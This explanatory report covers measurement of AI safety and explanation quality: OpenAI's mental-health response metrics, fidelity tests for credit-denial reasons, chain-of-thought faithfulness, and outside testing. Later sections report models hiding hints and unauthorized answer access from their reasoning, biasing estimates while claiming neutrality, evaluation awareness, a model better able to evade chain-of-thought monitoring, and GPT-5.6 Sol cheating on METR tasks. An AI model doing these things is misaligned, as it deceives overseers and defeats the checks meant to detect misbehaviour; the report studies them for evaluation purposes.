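More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, gave feedback or rated answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists graded more than 1,800 responses from new and old models. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. OpenAI called this agreement fair, but how good it is depends on the share of responses they rejected, because two graders who each rejected 20% at random would agree 68% of the time.

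On 3 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the August version of GPT-5 with one trained on this work. The table shows how common the three kinds of conversation were and how much unwanted responses decreased. The decreases on the test sets are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
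| Messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Unwanted responses on test sets, August version | 73% | 23% | 50% |
| Unwanted responses on test sets, October version | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Fall on test sets | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in real traffic | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |

These percentages are small, but Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

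Two of the test sets show steeper falls than real traffic does. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built these sets around cases its existing models had handled badly, so a poor score for the August version was to be expected. Some of those failures will have been bad luck, so even an unimproved model would get some of the cases right on a second attempt. The clinicians found smaller falls, but they compared the new model with GPT-4o, so their results do not prove that the automated graders were too generous.

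The traffic figures have a different weakness because OpenAI published the reductions in unwanted responses but not the rates. A 65% reduction would leave 3.5% of responses unwanted if the old rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

### Why rare harms need two measurements

A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain, on average, one with signs of psychosis or mania. To collect 1,000 such messages, OpenAI would need to sample 10 million. A targeted test set provides hard cases immediately, and the company can run it before any user tries the new model.

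But a test set cannot show how often harm occurs. To estimate that, the company has to search real traffic. Because the cases are rare, most flags can be false, as with a sepsis alarm. If 1,000 of 10 million messages are relevant, a detector that finds 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others raises about 10,900 flags, of which only 8% are correct. Counting the flags would put the share of relevant messages at 0.11%, when the true share is 0.01%. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably.

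The two failure rates differ because the test consists of difficult cases, while most real traffic is easier. If a model fails on 8% of difficult cases and 0.1% of easier ones, and 2% of sensitive messages are difficult, its failure rate on sensitive messages is about 0.26%. Both the 8% and 0.26% rates are correct, and even the lower one matters at scale. If one message in 10,000 is sensitive, a service that handles two billion messages a day would give about 500 bad answers daily.

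Traffic estimates also capture behaviour that a test may distort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limitation, because a good score may then reflect how the model behaves during tests rather than how it treats users.

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also estimated failure rates on anonymized prompts chosen to resemble real traffic. These prompts give a more realistic mix of cases, although the recorded users cannot react to the new model's replies. The same system card shows how a grader can be wrong. GPT-5.5 scored low on hateful content, and staff traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

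### Scores for the models of 2026

By 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users who kept pressing the model over a long conversation. The percentages below, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026), are the share of the model's messages that complied with policy.

| | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
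| Emotional reliance | 98.7% | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Self-harm | 81.6% | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

These scores are not comparable with those of October 2025 because the tests have changed. They are also per message, which makes failures look rarer than they would per conversation. If failures were independent, 71% of conversations with ten replies about self-harm would have no violations with the June model, compared with 35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would raise both percentages.

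The decline on self-harm was statistically significant, but OpenAI saw no increase in unwanted responses when it tried GPT-5.6 Sol with real users. It released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. Perhaps few real users behave like the simulated ones, or perhaps the online test was not sensitive enough to detect a rare failure.

A larger drop followed in October. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports that the compliance score on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18 fell from 0.927 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.734 for its successor. The failure rate on these difficult cases rose from about 7% to 27%. OpenAI began giving the new model to free users on 8 October. The score does not measure how often teenagers received bad answers, but a result like this could block a launch under the rules OpenAI announced in 2025.

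Most of these tests cover emergencies, but much harmful flattery occurs in ordinary conversations about relationships or decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark that covers a wider range of situations and was developed with more than 80 mental health experts.

### What outside testers found

The most extensive independent test supports OpenAI's claim of progress. In August 2026 the research organization Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users and 77 model versions from several companies. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude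 Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Transluce tested GPT-4o through OpenAI's developer interface, so its figures do not describe the update that OpenAI withdrew. It also found weaknesses that an overall score could hide. Recent models still helped with creative writing when details suggested that the story was about the user's own suicide, and a few helped write farewell notes. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer interfaces. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized data on how people use their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic but left the test partly dependent on the companies' cooperation.

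Common Sense Media, a US child safety group, got less favourable results when it tested the product ChatGPT for Teens. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reported on 7 October that the group found promised safeguards did not work as described. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported that it found failures in five areas and called the product an unacceptable risk. The new Luna model did not reach free users until 8 October, so its lower score cannot explain these results. In August, OpenAI had reported strong performance on its own tests for users under 18. Both findings can be true because OpenAI's scores measure the model's responses, while a teenager's safety also depends on age settings, parental controls and alerts.

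## Whether the reasons a system gives are the real ones

A US lender that uses a model to refuse a loan must tell the applicant why, and many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. These explanations can be plausible but false. To test one, an evaluator changes a factor it cites and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. If a lender blames heavy use of credit cards, the model's estimate of the applicant's risk should fall when the evaluator lowers the card balance. If a chatbot says it chose a hotel because it is near the station, it should choose differently when the evaluator changes the hotel's location to one far from the station.

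### What US lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing credit, usually no more than four. Under Regulation B, which implements the first act, the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but it does not have to explain how each factor counted against the applicant. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces these rules to two aims, and a wrong reason defeats both. Lenders who must state their grounds are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the grounds can correct errors or improve their finances.

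The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, confirmed in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons even when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page, but the duty remains because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. The CFPB revised Regulation B in April 2026, but the official commentary still contained the rules on accurate reasons when Shanklin and colleagues consulted it in June.

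### Shapley attribution

In a simple scorecard, each factor adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, so a lender can read the main reasons for a decision from the points. In a machine learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 10% risk of default. Heavy card use alone raises this to 16%, a short credit history alone raises it to 12%, and both together raise it to 24%. The combined rise is 14 percentage points, but the separate rises add up to only 8.

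Shapley attribution divides the whole rise among the factors. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. The lender adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages each factor's contribution across those orders.

| Order | Card use adds | Short history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Card use first | 16 − 10 = 6 | 24 − 16 = 8 |
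| Short history first | 24 − 12 = 12 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| **Average** | **9** | **5** |

Card use therefore accounts for 9 of the 14 points and history for 5. The shares always add up to the total. Two factors can be ordered in only two ways, but ten can be ordered in 3.6 million, so lenders estimate the shares with software such as the SHAP package.

Paying off the cards would lower the applicant's risk from 24% to 12%. This is a fall of 12 points rather than 9, because it would also remove the extra risk from the combination. A longer history would lower the risk by 8 points, because it too would remove that extra risk. An evaluator who expects each change to match its Shapley share will conclude that a correct calculation is wrong.

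The shares also depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Suppose a simple model adds 2 points of risk for every 10 percentage points of card use and 1 point for every missing year of credit history. An applicant uses 60% of her card limit and has a three-year history. Compared with applicants who only just passed, who use 55% and have eight years, her card use adds 1 point and her shorter history adds 5, so history is the main reason. Compared with very strong applicants, who use 10% and have nine years, her card use adds 10 points and her history adds 6, so card use becomes the main reason.

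Regulation B's commentary accepts more than one comparison group, including applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference close to the passing score, because the notice should show where the application fell short. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a Shapley method for these notices that allowed for such a reference, but they used a much stronger profile in their example.

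### The FinRegLab study

FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, and Stanford's business school ran the first large independent test of commercial explanation tools for lending. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) updated results first published in 2022. The researchers trained several credit models on US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and picked 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk of default was above 10%, the cut-off for refusal. They took nine tools, five from companies and four open-source, and used each to generate four reasons for every refusal.

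The researchers tested fidelity in two ways. First, they found the person in the data most similar to the refused applicant on the four features the tool had named. If the model approved that person, something the tool had not named must have affected the refusal. Second, they changed the four features in the applicant's favour and recalculated the risk. As a baseline, they repeated both tests with four features chosen at random.

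Most of the tools used either SHAP or LIME. LIME slightly alters one applicant's data many times, fits a simple linear model to the results and takes the reasons from that model's weights. In the table, "SHAP" refers to the four tools that named the features with the largest harmful contributions. The complex models are a boosted tree ensemble and a neural network, each with hundreds of inputs.

| | Complex models: similar applicant approved | Complex models: approved after changes | Logistic regression: similar applicant approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
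|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

A good tool has a low figure for similar applicants and a high one after changes. On complex models, SHAP did well and LIME was little better than chance. On the logistic regression, however, changing the features LIME named reversed more refusals than changing those SHAP named. A lender that replaces a simple model with a complex one therefore needs to test its explanation tool again, even if the tool worked before.

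Two other tools used SHAP but ranked features by the size of their contribution, regardless of direction, so their rankings can include a feature that helped the applicant. These tools also had lower fidelity on complex models. The underlying calculation was similar, so a lender cannot rely on the name of the method when it buys a tool.

Changing the features named in even the best reasons seldom reversed a refusal. Some applicants were far above the cut-off, and each of several hundred features had only a small effect. The test also changed features without adjusting related ones. Lowering an applicant's current card balance while leaving her average balance for the past year unchanged captures only part of what would happen if she paid off her debt.

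The tools' explanations were only modestly consistent. When two SHAP tools explained the same refusal by the same complex model, they shared an average of 1.8 of the four features, compared with 2.4 for the logistic regression. Two LIME tools shared only 0.3. Some of the disagreement was superficial, because one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. After the researchers grouped related features into 14 categories, the SHAP tools agreed on about 2.3 of four reasons for complex models.

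Nobody knew the true reasons for each refusal, so Blattner and colleagues could show only that the named features mattered more than others, not that they mattered most. The credit bureau had also required them to hide some feature names from the companies, so the study did not cover how a lender turns features into the sentences a customer reads.

### Why explanation methods still disagree

Shanklin and colleagues showed in 2026 that part of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves. Suppose a model refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy or very high debt, and an applicant has both, but the notice names only the bankruptcy. If an evaluator keeps the bankruptcy and makes everything else normal, the model still refuses, so the stated reason is sufficient. If the evaluator removes the bankruptcy and keeps the debt, the model also refuses, so the notice is incomplete because it omits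 the debt. The paper proves that three common measures of fidelity, including one for each of these checks, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

They also give an example in which a correct Shapley calculation produces an unhelpful notice. The figures are on the scale the model uses to add up risk.

| Factor | Effect | Shapley share | Fall if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|---|
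| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Heavy card use | 4, only with a short history | 2 | 4 |
| Short credit history | 4, only with heavy card use | 2 | 4 |

A notice limited to two reasons would list late payments and recent applications, but correcting the card use alone would lower the score more than correcting either of those. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balance wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in the bankruptcy example, where neither change has any effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender has to choose its test to suit the notice's purpose and justify the choice.

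Grouping features can also change the reasons a system gives. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the Shapley share of a group does not generally equal the sum of its members' shares. Suppose risk rises by 6 points only when late card payments, late loan payments and high debt occur together. Each gets a Shapley share of 2 points, so the two payment features add up to 4. If the lender treats late payments as one factor from the start, late payments and high debt get 3 points each. A recent job change that adds 3.5 points on its own would rank below late payments in the first calculation and above them in the second.

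*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a model built from 32,581 loan applications. The two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but only one of their top three. The feature LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Notices to applicants rarely contain more than four reasons, so which reasons an applicant sees depends on the ranking.

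A faithful reason can also be uninformative. The most important features in this model included the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects past defaults. The applicant's record of defaults therefore ranked 16th of the 17 features, and a notice based on the ranking would not mention it. Pratama and Tseng observe that such a notice may be accurate about the model but misleading about the decision.

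They then asked phi-2, a small language model from 2023, to turn the results into a short explanation. One applicant earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount, and the credit model predicted a 94% risk of default. The explanation omitted the largest factor by far, the size of the loan, and attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing, all of which had lowered the prediction. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and newer language models may do better. But they had already limited phi-2 to a short list of factors in the prompt and told it not to invent anything, so a lender cannot rely on instructions alone to prevent such errors.

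Pratama and Tseng recommend checking every generated explanation automatically. Each factor it names must be on the list the language model received, the direction of each factor's effect must be correct, and the largest factor must appear. If a check fails, the lender sends a fixed template instead.

### Planted hints in language models

Many language models also write out the reasoning for their answers, called a chain of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers tested whether this text mentioned what had changed a model's answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

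When the models used a hint to answer a question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 39%. When the hint included a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, Claude mentioned this 41% of the time and R1 19%. Someone reading the reasoning would usually have believed that the model had worked out the answer from the question.

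*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without any planted hints. One sign is a model that answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and also answers yes when asked in a separate conversation whether B is longer than A. If it argues for both answers, at least one argument is not what determined the answer.

Planted hints have become less useful because newer models often ignore them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,500 questions each, with something in every prompt that could bias the answer. Claude's reasoning acknowledged the bias in 75% of cases and GPT-4o's in 13%. But the bias clearly affected the answer in only 18 cases for Claude and 19 for GPT-4o, where it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In those cases, Claude's reasoning acknowledged the bias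 10 times (56%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 78%) and GPT-4o's did so 4 times (21%, with an interval of about 6% to 46%). With so few cases, chance alone could account for much of the difference between the models.

### Tests on models from 2026

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, replaced hints with outcomes that a model might prefer. In one test, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and adds that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate is above a certain number. In the paired prompt, the cause receives the donation if the estimate is below that number. The question is the same, so any consistent difference between the answers comes from the donation's condition.

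Most models showed some bias. In one example, an estimate below 40 million would benefit the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure several times until it reached 36 million, while repeatedly stating that it was ignoring the bet. Models from the Chinese Qwen family and Google's Gemini family also gave biased estimates, but they more often wrote that they were aiming for the result that would help the good cause, so a reader could have discovered the bias.

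Some other tests were closer to ordinary business use. When a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave a lower probability if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Coding agents from both companies gave higher grades to answers labelled as the work of a more capable model, although one model had written all the answers, and they seldom disclosed that the labels had influenced them. A firm that uses one AI system to grade another can avoid this bias by removing the labels.

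Many of these biases were small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models first, so the results are not a fair ranking of the models. Some companies keep their models' full reasoning private, and most tests of those models used the summaries that customers see.

The developers of the leading models publish their own measurements, but these are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews the measurements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to October 2026. It distinguishes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

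| Fault | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model settled on the answer first and then wrote a justification | Add a cue that changes the answer | The reasoning does not mention the cue |
| Writing helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake | The answer does not change as it should |
| The wording carries a hidden code | Paraphrase the reasoning | The model does worse, although the meaning is the same |

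None of the three companies reports a full set of these tests. Anthropic publishes a score for unfaithful reasoning, which has become less common in its more powerful models but still appears consistently. Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reasoned less faithfully than an earlier model in some situations.

OpenAI also reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra. Monitorability is how well a person or another model can detect certain behaviour, such as cheating on a task, by reading the model's written reasoning. Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may not contain the steps that led to its answer. It is also better at controlling what its reasoning contains when asked to. OpenAI says its evidence comes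 largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. It also says Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Soon after Anthropic's hint experiment, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replied that a chain of thought can be highly informative even if it is "unfaithful". A model can copy a hinted answer without any reasoning, so its chain of thought does not need to mention the hint. It is much harder to carry out a complicated plan, such as finding a way to cheat on a long programming task, without writing down some of the steps. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought may therefore detect serious misbehaviour well even if the model rarely mentions hints such as a professor's remark.

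Measurements from 2025 support this to some extent. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that leading models scored roughly 0.7 to 0.8 in a broad set of tests by Guan and others. The score is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, so a monitor that guesses at random gets 0.25, and one with 87% sensitivity and 87% specificity gets about 0.75. If the behaviour were rare, most of such a monitor's alarms would still be false, as with the sepsis alerts. The tests also predate GPT-6 Astra, and METR's argument is weaker for a model that needs to write less.

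A good monitoring score does not prove that the system's reasoning helped the monitor. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a small test in which a monitor correctly identified every case where a hint had changed the answer. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. An evaluator therefore has to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and compare the results.

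*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes another test, which measures whether a model's reasoning helps to predict what it will do next. A predictor reads the model's answer and reasoning for one case and predicts its answer to a similar one. If a model says it rejected an expense claim because the receipt was missing, the predictor should expect it to approve the same claim with a receipt. An explanation can pass this test without listing everything that influenced the answer.

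### Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Testing whether a faithful explanation also helps its reader requires an experiment with people. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 US clinicians to judge whether patients with breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only a model's diagnosis, and others also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the diagnosis. The researchers deliberately biased some of the models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over.

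| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations for the biased models often highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the disease, which should have warned the clinicians. Their accuracy was only about 2 points higher with these explanations than without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So an explanation that reveals a fault to an expert who knows what to look for may not protect a busy user. The clinicians answered an online survey about written cases, so they might behave differently with real patients.

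Blattner and colleagues used data alone to measure how useful explanations were to refused borrowers. They asked companies to propose changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed an average of eight changes, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. For the complex tree model, they proposed 62 changes, which would have got only 36% approved. One tool reached 98%, but with an average of 235 changes per applicant. Many of the proposed changes were also larger than any the researchers had seen people make in a year. A notice can therefore give the true reasons and still leave the applicant without a practical way to qualify.

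### What firms do with a poor result

A lender whose explanations fail a fidelity test can choose a simpler model. Pratama and Tseng's results show roughly what the lender might lose by doing so. They tested their models on 6,517 applications, of which 1,422 ended in default.

| Model | Good applicants refused | Defaults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five models | 40 | 364 |
| Random forest | 44 | 370 |
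| Logistic regression | 570 | 473 |

Replacing the ensemble with a random forest, which combines many decision trees, would have cost this lender very little, but the lender would still need a tool such as SHAP to find the reasons. Staff can read the logistic regression's reasons directly, but it refused 14 times as many good applicants, leaving those who would otherwise have received a loan worse off despite the simpler explanation.

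Some lenders restrict the model instead of replacing it. They can remove inputs that largely repeat each other, so that the effect of one debt is not divided among ten inputs that measure it. They can also require that higher income never raise the predicted risk. In Pratama and Tseng's unrestricted model, income raised the risk for about half of the applicants and lowered it for the rest, partly because its effect depended on the size of the loan. The income requirement prevents a notice from misstating the direction of income's effect, but it may remove a real pattern that made the model more accurate.

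If the model is sound and only the notice is poor, the lender can change the comparison group, calculate the shares for whole groups of related features, or go back to fixed templates. No lender appears to have published both a failed fidelity test and the change it made in response, so there is little evidence on which remedy firms prefer.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the fall in monitorability and said that preserving monitorability remains a core research goal. Firms that deploy such a model usually cannot retrain it, but they can check its actions directly and change its input. In Betley and colleagues' grading test, an instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's coding agent but not in OpenAI's. A firm that adds such an instruction would have to rerun the test to know whether it worked.

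Developers mostly repeat these tests when they release a model. Davies and Bearman say that OpenAI, for example, has published comparisons of monitors with and without access to the model's reasoning in its release reports since GPT-5.4 Thinking. They recommend testing faithfulness before and after the final stages of training at every major release, because that training can make reasoning less faithful.

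No lender appears to have published a schedule for testing its notices, and the US bank guidance in force since April 2026 sets no interval for validating the models behind them. Regular checks need not be expensive. A lender could draw 300 notices at random every month and compare the factors and directions in each with the model's calculations. If it found no errors, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of its notices contained such errors.

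## Outside testers in ordinary firms and AI companies

Validators at a bank are its own employees, and the academics who tested Epic's sepsis model chose their own questions. A firm can also invite an outside tester. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot arranged such testing in 2025 for organizations already using generative AI. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

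### Seventeen applications and sixteen testers

The AI Verify Foundation (2025), a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the pilot with IMDA in February 2025. The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 specialist testing firms. The deployers included banks, insurers, hospitals, software companies and an airport operator, and about half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. Nine of the applications were in full use, seven were in beta or open to a limited group, and one was still in testing. Twelve served staff and five served customers or the public.

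The tester had to be a different organization from the one that built or deployed the application, and it had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the scores, which probably made firms more willing to take part. The pilot is therefore evidence of how firms test, but not of how well their systems work.

### A hospital, an airport and a fraud team

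Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarize reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and to recommend when the patient should come back. The recommendation has to follow US guidelines. The hospital hoped to use the system widely without a person checking every summary, but it doubted the open-source metric that scored the summaries automatically. The AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the alternative that the consultancy SoftServe built.

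The hospital supplied about 100 past reports for which its experts had recorded the correct answers. It also changed its prompt so that the model listed eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps, in a fixed format. SoftServe's scripts compared first the facts and then the recommendation with the experts' answers. Because the guidelines are a set of rules, SoftServe could also write them as code and check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. No language model graded the answers. The work took the two teams about 30 hours.

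Sometimes the recommendation was right although a fact was wrong. For example, if either one large polyp or many small ones would call for an early return, a model that misreads a polyp's size will still give the right date for a patient with many polyps, but not for a patient with only one large polyp. A test of the final recommendation alone would miss this fault. The scripts also did not cover some unusual cases.

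The scores are confidential. The case study reports that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but SoftServe had used the one-at-a-time method to prepare the reference answers, so the comparison needs a separate test. It also suggests attaching the source text to each fact and sending low-confidence cases to a person. It reports no change to the application beyond the new output format. A hospital that wants to stop checking by hand would need to test more than 100 reports, since a score of 95% on 100 reports is compatible with a true accuracy of about 89%.

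Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions. The AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes how two firms tested it. PRISM Eval used automated red-teaming, in which software tries to provoke unsafe answers, to test six areas of content. Guardrails AI generated many realistic questions to look for invented facts, toxic answers and needless refusals. The metric for needless refusals was the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have answered.

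Testers need a second number alongside that metric, because it doesn't show how many legitimate requests a chatbot refuses. If a chatbot refuses 10 of 1,000 requests and 5 of those refusals are wrong, it scores 50%. A chatbot that refuses 200 of the 1,000, 60 of them wrongly, scores a better 30% but turns away twelve times as many people with a legitimate question.

Tookitaki, a financial technology company, has an assistant that writes accounts of suspected money laundering. Its tester, Resaro, altered 100 ordinary queries by removing values and inserting numerical and logical errors. Resaro measured whether the names, dates and amounts in the assistant's accounts were present and correct. If an account should contain ten such facts and contains eight, of which six are correct, its precision is 75% (six of eight) and its recall is 60% (six of ten). An investigator needs both, because a short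 account can have perfect precision and still omit an important payment.

### Choosing risks, making data and looking inside

Participants found it hard to decide what to test. At least 15 of the 17 deployers prioritized testing for inaccurate, incomplete or unstable answers, and many also worried about unsafe content or breaches of their industry's rules. Other concerns depended on how the system was used. A company that screens job candidates tested for bias by sex and race, and a firm that builds chatbots for Malaysian public services worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities.

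Hardly anyone had suitable test data. Public benchmarks were useful for general risks such as toxic language, but they don't contain the right answers about a particular firm's internal documents. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) similarly found that fixed test sets could not capture how people used a health chatbot. One tester therefore had a language model write questions from the documents behind a road safety chatbot. This is quick, but such questions tend to reuse the documents' wording and be answerable from them, whereas a real driver may ask about something the documents don't cover.

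Testing each step of an application separately helps a firm decide what to repair. Suppose a chatbot searches a firm's documents and answers questions from what it finds. If the search finds the right passage 80% of the time and the model then answers correctly 95% of the time, the chatbot is right in 76% of cases, assuming it always fails without the passage. Even a perfect language model would raise this only to 80%, so the firm should improve the search first. In the pilot, the testing firm QuantPi scored the search layer of an investment research assistant separately.

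### Checking a language model that grades another

Human experts cannot read every answer each time a firm repeats a test. The pilot's participants often used a language model as the judge, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* recommends calibrating such judges against people. To do this, experts grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator compares the two. Suppose they grade 200 answers:

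| | Experts: acceptable | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: acceptable** | 171 | 12 |
| **Judge: wrong** | 9 | 8 |

They agree on 179 answers, or 89.5%. That sounds good, but a judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the judge and the experts kept their overall pass rates (91.5% and 90%) but graded at random, they would agree 83.2% of the time:

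κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.895 − 0.832) ÷ (1 − 0.832) ≈ 0.38

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The value is low because the judge caught only 8 of the 20 wrong answers.

The judge's average is still close to the truth, because the good answers it rejects partly offset the bad ones it accepts. It would rate 91.5% of answers acceptable, when the true figure is 90%. The errors matter more when the firm repeats the test. Suppose the application gets much worse and only 70% of its answers are acceptable. The judge still passes 95% of the good answers and 60% of the bad ones, so it rates 84.5% acceptable. The firm would see a fall of 7 points instead of the true 20.

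A firm that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (judge's pass rate − pass rate for wrong answers) ÷ (pass rate for good answers − pass rate for wrong answers)

true share = (0.845 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 − 0.60) = 0.70

But the 60% comes from only 20 wrong answers, and its 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, so the experts need to grade many more wrong answers than a random sample would contain. They also need to grade a new sample whenever the firm changes the application or the judge, because a new model may make mistakes that are harder to spot. At least two experts should grade some of the same answers, because the judge is unlikely to agree consistently with experts who disagree with each other.

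Where a simpler check exists, as in the hospital's case, the firm may not need a judge at all.

### After the pilot

IMDA released a voluntary testing guide for consultation, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks it covers at this stage: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial attack. Chandrasekaran writes in *Testing for Trust* that, after more than 14 years in software quality assurance, he found the guide surprisingly familiar.

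The foundation also planned to continue the pairings in another form and had signed up the first members of a new group. In May 2026 Resaro, one of the pilot's testers, and the non-profit Partnership on AI published a report whose case studies include work connected with the pilot. According to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*, the report's method grades each quality on a five-level scale instead of pass or fail, and supports ongoing assessment rather than a single certificate.

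No participant appears to have published a second test of the same application by early December 2026. The first scores are confidential, so outsiders could not have compared them with later ones. The pilot shows that outside testing of an application is practical, but not that it improved the applications.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The Singapore testers examined finished applications. Evaluators of the most advanced models also want to know how a model behaves during training and when the developer's own staff use it, but they can learn little about either from access to the finished model.

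METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Its main metric is the time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. OpenAI had to approve the report. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

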